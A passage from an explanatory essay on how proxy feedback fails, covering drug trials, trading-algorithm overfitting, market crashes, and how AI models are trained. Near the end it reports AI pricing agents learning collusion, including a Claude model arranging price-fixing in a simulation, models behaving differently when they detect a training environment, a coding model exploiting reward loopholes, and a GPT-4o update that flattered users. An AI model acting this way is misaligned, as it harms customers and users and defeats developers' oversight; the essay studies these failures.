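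Fialuridine took much longer to do visible damage. In 1993, the US National Institutes of Health gave this antiviral drug to 15 people with chronic hepatitis B in a trial planned to last 24 weeks. In earlier trials of up to four weeks, the amount of virus had fallen. In the thirteenth week, a patient went into hospital with liver failure, and the researchers told everyone to stop taking the drug. Seven patients developed severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants.

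The drug had been poisoning mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not predicted this. Part of the reason, at least in mice, seems to be that their mitochondria lack a transporter that carries the drug into human mitochondria. Two decades later, researchers reproduced the liver failure within two weeks in mice whose livers contained human cells.

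The four-week trial was long enough to measure the drug's benefit but too short to reveal its harm, and the animal tests covered the wrong biology. The score for antiviral effect was reasonably accurate, and there is no sign that selecting for that effect made the drug more toxic.

### CAST and the suppression of irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The FDA approved two especially effective ones, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986. In a pilot study of 502 patients, each suppressed the extra beats in about 80% of the patients who took it, compared with 37% on placebo.

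The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs prevented deaths. Patients first took the drugs knowing they were receiving them. The researchers kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, which was the usual measure of success, and then randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo.

In April 1989, the researchers stopped the flecainide and encainide parts of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). By then, flecainide had been on the market for more than three years. The writer Thomas Moore later estimated in *Deadly Medicine* that such drugs had killed about 50,000 Americans, although this is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error.

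The harm was closely connected to the effect the drugs were selected for. Both drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which suppresses extra beats but can also set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart. Researchers chose drugs in the pilot study for strong suppression, and doctors adjusted treatment until they achieved it. Each step improved the proxy and exposed more patients to the danger. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. The extra beats were at least partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, so suppressing them did not remove the risk.

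Scannell and Bosley's model does not capture this kind of failure, because in it a weak test advances too many useless drugs, but drugs with better test results are never worse on average. CAST shows that a relationship observed in untreated patients can reverse once doctors act on it. Flecainide still helps some patients with otherwise healthy hearts, so the fault was in both the drug and how doctors chose and judged the treatment.

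A trial that measures deaths can catch such a mistake before a drug goes on sale. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, by 72% in a trial of about 15,000 people. But 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group, and Pfizer abandoned it in December 2006. It is less certain here that the harm came from relying on HDL as a proxy, because later research suggested that the drug also raised blood pressure through a mechanism separate from its effect on HDL.

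### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. The drug was also popular for morning sickness, but taken early in pregnancy, it could prevent a child's arms and legs from developing. Widukind Lenz, a doctor in Hamburg, connected the drug to the deformities in November 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany later that month. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with the resulting defects.

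The thalidomide disaster was a failure of test coverage, because nobody had properly tested the drug in pregnancy before its release. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and making it a better one would not have made it more dangerous to a fetus. Tests on pregnant mice or rats might still have missed the problem, because those animals are much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits and people. Detection was slow partly because the damage became visible only at birth, months after the mother had taken the drug.

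In the United States, Frances Kelsey at the FDA repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The manufacturer still distributed tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American children. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe before selling them.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is harder to classify. Older painkillers block two related enzymes, and blocking one of them can cause stomach bleeding. Merck's researchers looked for a molecule that blocked only the other and found one. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999.

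The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems compared with naproxen, an older painkiller, but 0.4% of the patients taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Forty-six people on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 on placebo. The difference emerged after about 18 months.

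Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, more than five years after its approval. Over 80 million people had taken it. FDA researcher David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

As with thalidomide, testing missed the danger for years, but the way rofecoxib was selected probably contributed to it. Rofecoxib blocked an enzyme that helps produce a substance that prevents clotting, but spared one that helps produce a substance that promotes it. This selectivity protected the stomach but may have harmed the heart. Unlike the suppression of extra beats in CAST, the score measured real benefits, less pain and less bleeding, but it left out the harm to the heart that came with them.

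### What limits the harm

A drug molecule does not learn, copy itself or pursue anything. An antibiotic stays the same even when bacteria evolve resistance to it. Apart from a few products such as live vaccines, which can evolve after release, patients take the same substance that researchers tested. A drug reaches more people only if somebody makes, sells and prescribes it, so a company or regulator can end most new exposure by stopping the supply. This does not always help people already exposed. Some of the fialuridine patients kept getting worse after their last dose because the drug had become part of their mitochondrial DNA.

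Staged trials limit how many people a dangerous drug can harm before anyone notices the problem. TGN1412 injured six people, and the fatal fialuridine trial involved 15. If developers had sold either drug after the animal tests, thousands of people might have taken it before doctors recognized the pattern. The record therefore supports the view that real-world feedback prevents large accidents when harms are quick or conspicuous, provided that exposure grows slowly and somebody can stop the trial.

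The protection is weaker for rare or slow harms. Based on averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, a successful drug goes through two Phase 1, two Phase 2 and three Phase 3 trials, with about 2,500 participants in all. Even if all of them took the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing even once. An increase in a common problem, such as heart attacks, is even harder to recognize, because each case has other plausible causes. Doctors can report suspected side effects after approval, but CAST and APPROVe detected the danger by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Such a comparison is harder to arrange once doctors believe a drug works. Before CAST, some doctors thought it would be unethical to give anyone the placebo.

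## Algorithmic trading: backtests, crashes and learned collusion

Testing a trading rule on past prices costs almost nothing and can't hurt anyone. Traders can therefore search as heavily as people who use genetic algorithms, and unlike drug developers, they can start using the best candidate the next morning. Many of the rules they find work only on past prices. However, the best-known accidents in automated trading had little to do with this kind of search.

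### From past prices to live trading

A popular type of trading rule compares two averages of a stock's price, one over the last m days and one over a longer period of n days. The trader owns the stock whenever the m-day average is higher. If both periods can be up to 200 days, there are 19,900 versions of the rule. A computer can quickly *backtest* each one, calculating the profits and losses it would have made on past prices.

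The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and expressed per year. A ratio of 1 means that the average yearly excess return is as large as its typical fluctuation.

The strategy that wins the search often faces a second selection. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) describes an investment committee that looks at a strategy's worst past losses and its similarity to existing strategies, and in effect requires a minimum Sharpe ratio. The researcher can't tell whether a strategy is good or was lucky over the period tested, and pitches only strategies that meet these criteria. The committee therefore selects on the same historical record as the original search, and running more backtests adds no history to that record.

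Live trading gives high-fidelity feedback, since profit is what the trader wants. The feedback is quick but noisy. After y years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of S has an average return about S × √y standard errors above zero. At a ratio of 0.4, within the range that the 2019 paper calls commonplace among managed futures funds, reaching two standard errors takes 25 years. At a ratio of 10, which is conceivable for a program that trades thousands of times a day, it takes about two weeks.

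Large orders also move the price against the trader who placed them, and other traders may discover the same strategy and compete away the profit.

### How many worthless rules it takes

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues worked out how easily a search can find an impressive backtest by luck in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2013). Suppose every rule is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each rule's ratio, measured over one year, then approximately follows a standard bell curve. The best of N unrelated rules has an expected ratio of m(N), the same expected maximum as in the N-candidate model. Over y years, luck partly averages out, so the expected best ratio is m(N)/√y.

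| Worthless rules tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data | Years of data at which the expected best ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 45 | 2.21 | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 23.6 |

With five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 unrelated rules should therefore expect to find one with a ratio of about 1, even if none of them works. That is a small search, since seven yes-or-no settings give 128 versions of a rule.

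Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the problem on about four years of artificial daily prices that followed a random walk, so no rule could predict them. They looked for the best monthly trading pattern by varying the day of entry, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations was to buy on the eleventh business day of the month and hold for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the other 8,799 attempts gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero.

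If the 8,800 rules had been unrelated, the expected best ratio would have been about 1.9. But buying on the eleventh is nearly the same bet as buying on the twelfth, so the effective number of trials was much smaller. A search can explore far less than its number of candidates suggests.

This is the optimizer's curse again. Correcting for it requires knowing how many rules the researcher tried, which people selling strategies seldom disclose. Setting aside some data for a final test helps only if nobody resumes the search after seeing the result. Bailey and colleagues praise a stricter method used by Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices.

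A worthless trading rule should earn nothing on average before costs. Bailey and colleagues argue that overfitted rules can do worse, because profits sometimes tend to reverse. If a rule's cumulative profit keeps returning to some long-run level, unusually good past results make poor future results more likely, and the search selects the rules with the best past results. They showed this in simulations that had the reversal built in, which don't establish how often it happens to real strategies.

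### What happens when strategies go live

Banks sell trading strategies with published rules, so outsiders can compare the backtests with later results. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% from backtest to live trading. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the strategies came from 15 banks and that the median ratio was 1.20 in backtests but 0.31 live. The percentage fall was over 30 points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

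Luck alone probably doesn't explain the backtests. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that they covered 10.7 years on average. Over that period, a bank would have to try more than 10,000 unrelated worthless rules to expect a best ratio of 1.20. The live ratio also stayed positive. This fits Bailey and colleagues' suspicion that most successful backtests combine some real insight with some overfitting. But the sample included only strategies with enough data, from a database of about 3,000, so it may leave out some that failed quickly.

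Live results can also get worse because other people copy the strategy. McLean and Pontiff separated this effect from overfitting in a 2016 study of 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower than in the original data after each paper's data ended but before its publication, and 58% lower after publication. Overfitting can explain at most about 26 points of the 58-point decline, and they attribute the other 32 to investors who had read the research.

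Academic theory seems to add little protection against overfitting. Published predictors keep about 53% of their original return after the sample ends, compared with about 51% for predictors found by mechanically mining data.

For most traders, the damage from a bad backtest is a disappointing investment. Bailey and colleagues warn that the damage is more serious if traders trust the backtest enough to borrow heavily.

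### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose stocks by computer model suffered record losses. They bought some stocks and sold others short, meaning they borrowed and sold them to profit if the price fell. Holding both kinds of position was supposed to protect the funds from general market movements. Press reports soon put month-to-date losses at 5% to 30% for some of the most consistently profitable funds. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row.

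The funds would not disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day, it bought the previous day's worst-performing stocks and sold short the best. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on August 7, 8 and 9, then gained 5.92% on August 10. Real funds multiplied such losses by borrowing, and they had borrowed more over the years because the strategies were earning less. In the simulation, the average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007.

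Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of them cut their own positions, which moved prices further, and many had sold too much by August 10 to benefit fully from the recovery. Khandani and Lo later used transaction data to refine this account in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011). They found signs of a brief sell-off on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6, followed by a withdrawal of market-making capital starting on August 8. The evidence is indirect, as they stress, but the quick recovery is hard to explain if the strategies had simply stopped working.

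Search may have contributed by making the funds' portfolios similar, since many firms were searching the same price records for the same kinds of pattern. But similar portfolios can fail this way even if search didn't produce them. Khandani and Lo imagine that many funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and sell short every stock with an even one. If one large fund then had to close its positions quickly, all the others would lose money too.

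Backtests would have given little warning, because the danger came from how many other people were now using the strategy. The simulated strategy showed no sign of stress even in August 1998, when a crisis ruined many bond-trading funds. Many quantitative funds had similar but slower losses over several weeks in June and July 2025, and traders again put much of the blame on crowded positions.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

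On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Among individual stocks, Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account, a joint report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the report, traders were already nervous that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

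Trading volume is normally a reasonable proxy for how much a market can absorb. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the selling program sell faster, even though few traders wanted to buy. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

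The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilized and began to recover, but many individual stocks kept falling for a while. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

People still disagree about the cause. In a statement reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange operator, CME, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. So the order was not enormous, but a fairly small order can do a lot of damage if the volume around it consists of traders passing contracts to one another.

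Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this slightly speeds up price changes, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buyers.

In 2015, the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in their own paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market and found almost no connection between orders like his, placed far from the current price, and later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and find the official explanation consistent with the data. Sarao later pleaded guilty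 to spoofing, the offense of placing such orders to mislead others, but his plea does not settle whether his orders contributed to the crash.

Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. The same share trades in several places, and traders normally keep its prices close together by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving the large seller with only local buyers. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, the stocks whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash.

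All of these accounts could be true even if no program produced by search malfunctioned. The selling program followed a simple rule that somebody had chosen, and the crash fits what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which parts interact in ways nobody planned for. Trading firms had probably used search to tune some of the high-frequency programs for profit, which doesn't include the cost to everyone else. But as Aldrich and colleagues point out, analysts don't have access to the programs' specifications, so we don't know how much search contributed.

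### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents the cause unusually well.

Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg.

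In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When trading opened on August 1, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling without a counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

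Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. During the incident, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

People wrote both pieces of code without using search, understood what each was for, and made an ordinary mistake when installing one of them. Knight is therefore a useful control case for the argument that AI is special. A program that nobody optimized did more damage in less than an hour than most bad backtests could, because it acted quickly, controlled a great deal of money and had nothing to stop it. If the server had been running a product of search, people might easily have blamed the accident on its opacity.

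### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Automated pricing can also go wrong even when its rules are very simple. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on AI safety* mentions a not very rare book that was once priced at $24 million on Amazon. Two sellers were using programs that each based its price on the other's. One charged slightly less than its rival and the other about 27% more, so the price rose by more than a quarter each time both updated. That mistake was conspicuous and helped nobody, but programs that learn by trial and error can raise prices in ways that are much more profitable and harder to notice.

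Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the standard experiment in 2020. Two simulated firms sold competing products, and each used a program to choose among 15 prices. The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous round, so there were 225. After charging price p in situation s, a program updated its estimate:

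new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how much weight the latest result gets, and δ determines how much future profit counts. The two programs often tried random prices at first, then did so less and less. They could not communicate with each other, and their code included no instructions to cooperate.

The programs nevertheless learned to charge well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, their profits reached about 85% in a representative case. This fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

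To find out whether prices were high because the programs were colluding or because they had failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level over the next several rounds. This punishment made the original price cut unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from undercutting one another.

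One objection is that the programs took far too long to learn. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete against rivals it had not trained with. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue on such grounds that the experiment provides little evidence about real markets.

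Less direct evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the risk is real. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the period after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, stations that adopted the software increased their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with just two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did.

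Stations without competitors did not benefit, though they should have if the software had merely been better at predicting demand. The increase also took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs were learning. Still, the researchers could not inspect the software and had to infer who was using it.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied the same question in financial markets. In their simulations, Q-learning programs with private information about an asset's value learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and earned more as a result. When there was little random trading by others, the programs punished rivals for trading too much, much like Calvano's sellers. When there was a lot, flawed learning led to a similar result. An aggressive strategy would sometimes lose money by chance, and the programs then rarely tried it again, so their low estimate of its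 value was never corrected. Because all the programs avoided aggressive trading for this reason, all of them profited. In both cases, prices reflected less of the programs' private information.

Language models may not need the long training. In work first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer instructed models such as GPT-4 to set prices for simulated firms and seek long-run profit. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Some of the models' written plans included concerns about starting a price war. In a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs described in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximize its bank balance, recruited its competitors into an explicit price-fixing arrangement.

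Learned collusion is the clearest case in this field of harm that comes from search itself. It also shows that rich feedback does not always remove faults. Each firm scores its program on the firm's own profit, which it can measure accurately and quickly, but that score leaves out the harm to customers. Better feedback and a longer search would therefore make the programs better at colluding. If the firms only wanted good prices and did not foresee the collusion, it counts as an accident, but they have little reason to fix it.

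### Circuit breakers and position limits

A *circuit breaker* stops trading automatically when prices move too far or orders become too unbalanced. The most famous success is the five-second pause in May 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses because they let buyers return together instead of racing to trade ahead of each other. The timing of the recovery fits this explanation, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. During the crash, reports of trades in a major stock fund arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterward. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again.

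After 2010, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks and tightened those for the whole market. The new rules had mixed results on August 24, 2015. According to the SEC analysis reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, trading in E-mini futures stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. after a 5% fall, but the largest stock fund opened 5.2% down. Trading was then paused 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the funds traded for much less than the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not correct the prices while many of those shares were paused.

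In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls halted trading across the US stock market for 15 minutes on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though on three of the days the market closed lower than when it had paused. A further fall is reasonable if the bad news is real, because a pause is meant to stop a fall in which selling causes more selling.

A badly designed trading halt can make a market fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close, investors rushed to sell after the first halt, before the second could prevent them from selling. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

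*Position limits* restrict how much a firm or program can hold. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. The firm's monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. An SEC rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders had been in force for about a year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

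An automatic limit could have stopped Power Peg without anyone knowing what was wrong with it, and would be equally effective on a program nobody understands. But such limits work only when the harm shows up as a sudden price change or an unusually large position, and collusion produces neither. In Germany, researchers could look for collusion only because the law requires petrol stations to report every price change to a public authority, and even then their first results came three years after the software appeared.

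## How AI is trained and how much of its feedback is real

A trading firm usually tests a rule on past prices before risking money on it. AI developers do something similar on a much larger scale, using an enormous amount of computation to train each model. Most of the feedback in training comes from recorded text and simulated tasks. Live use contributes less, though in 2025 and 2026 at least one company began updating its language models on users' reactions within hours.

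### Gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random values and tries to lower a *loss*, a score for which smaller is better. Gradient descent repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples and calculate the loss.
2. For every parameter, calculate how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient.
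3. Move all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
4. Take a new batch and start again.

In symbols, with θ for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size:

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Step 2 uses a method called backpropagation, which works backward through the calculation and finds all the rates together, using about twice the computation of one run. Nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network would take a trillion runs for a network with a trillion parameters.

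This is still search, because the procedure scores a candidate network and keeps adjusting it to improve the score, and nobody decides what any parameter should do. But it adjusts a single network, whereas the biologists made ten nozzles and picked the best.

A gradient step is far more informative than a trial in a genetic algorithm. In a network with n parameters, almost any random mutation of the same small length as the gradient step has very little effect on the loss. The best of ten such mutations achieves on average only about 1.54/√n of the gradient step's improvement, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With a trillion parameters, that is about 1.5 millionths.

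Trial counts are therefore misleading here. A network might realistically read 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 60 million. Training would then take 250,000 steps, about as many as the trials in Thompson's tone experiment. Bits of selection are also a poor measure, because a gradient step doesn't choose from a set of known size.

### Training computation

The usable measure is computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. A common approximation is

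training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the network on one token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a network that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some leading models of 2026 are well below that trend. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026)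 points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

A leading model of 2026 thus takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the largest perhaps several times more. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* treats its confident estimates as accurate within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones within a factor of 30. Even a thirtyfold error hardly matters in a comparison with genetic algorithms, because the three-hour search for a walking robot would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP on a computer that performs 100 billion operations a second, or a hundred-billionth as much.

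The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to differences between the leading models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had expanded the later stages of training instead. Counting only the final training run also leaves out much of the search, since developers try many training recipes and keep the ones that work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments.

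### Recorded text

Five kinds of feedback shape current AI systems, although few systems use all of them:

| Feedback | Typical score | Usual delay | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Probability given to the token that came next | None | A record |
| Ratings | Which of two answers a rater prefers | Seconds to minutes | People, or a model imitating them |
| Checkable tasks | Whether the answer or program passes a test | Seconds to hours | Mostly simulation |
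| Live signals | Whether a user keeps the result | Seconds to hours | Real use |
| Physical operation | Whether a machine completes its task | Seconds to minutes | The real world, though often a simulation of it |

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 6.6 bits when p is 1%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well a model can compress text.

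Pretraining text covers nearly everything people do. Luck is also less of a problem than in backtesting, because pretraining mostly scores the network on text it has not read before. The network can't change that text, so it can't manipulate its score.

The weak point in AI's feedback is how well it matches what developers want. They want answers that are true and useful, but the training loss rewards answers that resemble what people wrote. A network trained on medical writing from 1988 would have learned that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack was good practice. More training on the same writing would not have corrected this, because CAST, the trial that discredited the practice, had not yet published its results.

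### Ratings by people and models

Pretraining produces a network that continues text, which is not yet a helpful assistant. To get one, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers also use other language models as raters, often with a set of written principles to apply.

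The human raters are real, but they judge an answer without experiencing the results of using it. Someone who compares two answers about tax rarely files a return based on either. The score therefore measures how good an answer looks to a rater within a few minutes, and it covers only the prompts the developers collected and the kinds of people they hired. A reward model is further removed from real outcomes because it simulates the rater.

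### Tasks with checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a weight of +1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of training tries whole candidates (attempts at a task) and uses gradient descent to retain what worked.

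Such training can go on for a long time. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 improved steadily over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

Coding models learn mainly in simulated coding environments, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a typical case. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company took the openly available Kimi 2.5 model, pretrained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the software around the agent.

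Jackson and colleagues consider coding unusually easy to simulate compared with robotics, because a copy of a programmer's computer can be very accurate. The programmer is much harder to simulate, because real users change their minds, leave out requirements and object to code that passes every test.

The copy of the computer can also have flaws. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that they then behave differently in training than in use. Ofria's digital organisms behaved similarly.

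The fidelity of the feedback depends on what the tests check, as GenProg's patches showed. Tests can cover only work that a program can mark. They also provide little information about long tasks, since a pass-or-fail check returns at most one bit even if the attempt took hours.

### Models updated from live use

Recommendation systems have learned continuously from clicks for years. Among language models, Cursor provides the best-documented cases. Its Tab model suggests edits while a programmer types, and in September 2025 the company described training it on whether users accepted them. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

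0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's training favors making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor needed about two hours to release each version and collect data for the next update.

Daily Dose of Data Science recounts that in March 2026 Cursor described using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if it is not significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

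Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer by giving them to different groups of users. Its edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are useful but modest improvements to a model that could already program. The live rewards also had loopholes, which Composer learned to exploit until Cursor closed them.

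The conditions of training and use are almost identical here, so coverage is excellent for the product's users and their tasks. Fidelity is better than in a simulation because users are trying to get real work done, but it is still imperfect. A programmer may keep an edit that contains a security hole, and if an attacker finds the hole a year later, the model will already have been rewarded for the edit.

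OpenAI also trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

### Robots, balloons and cars

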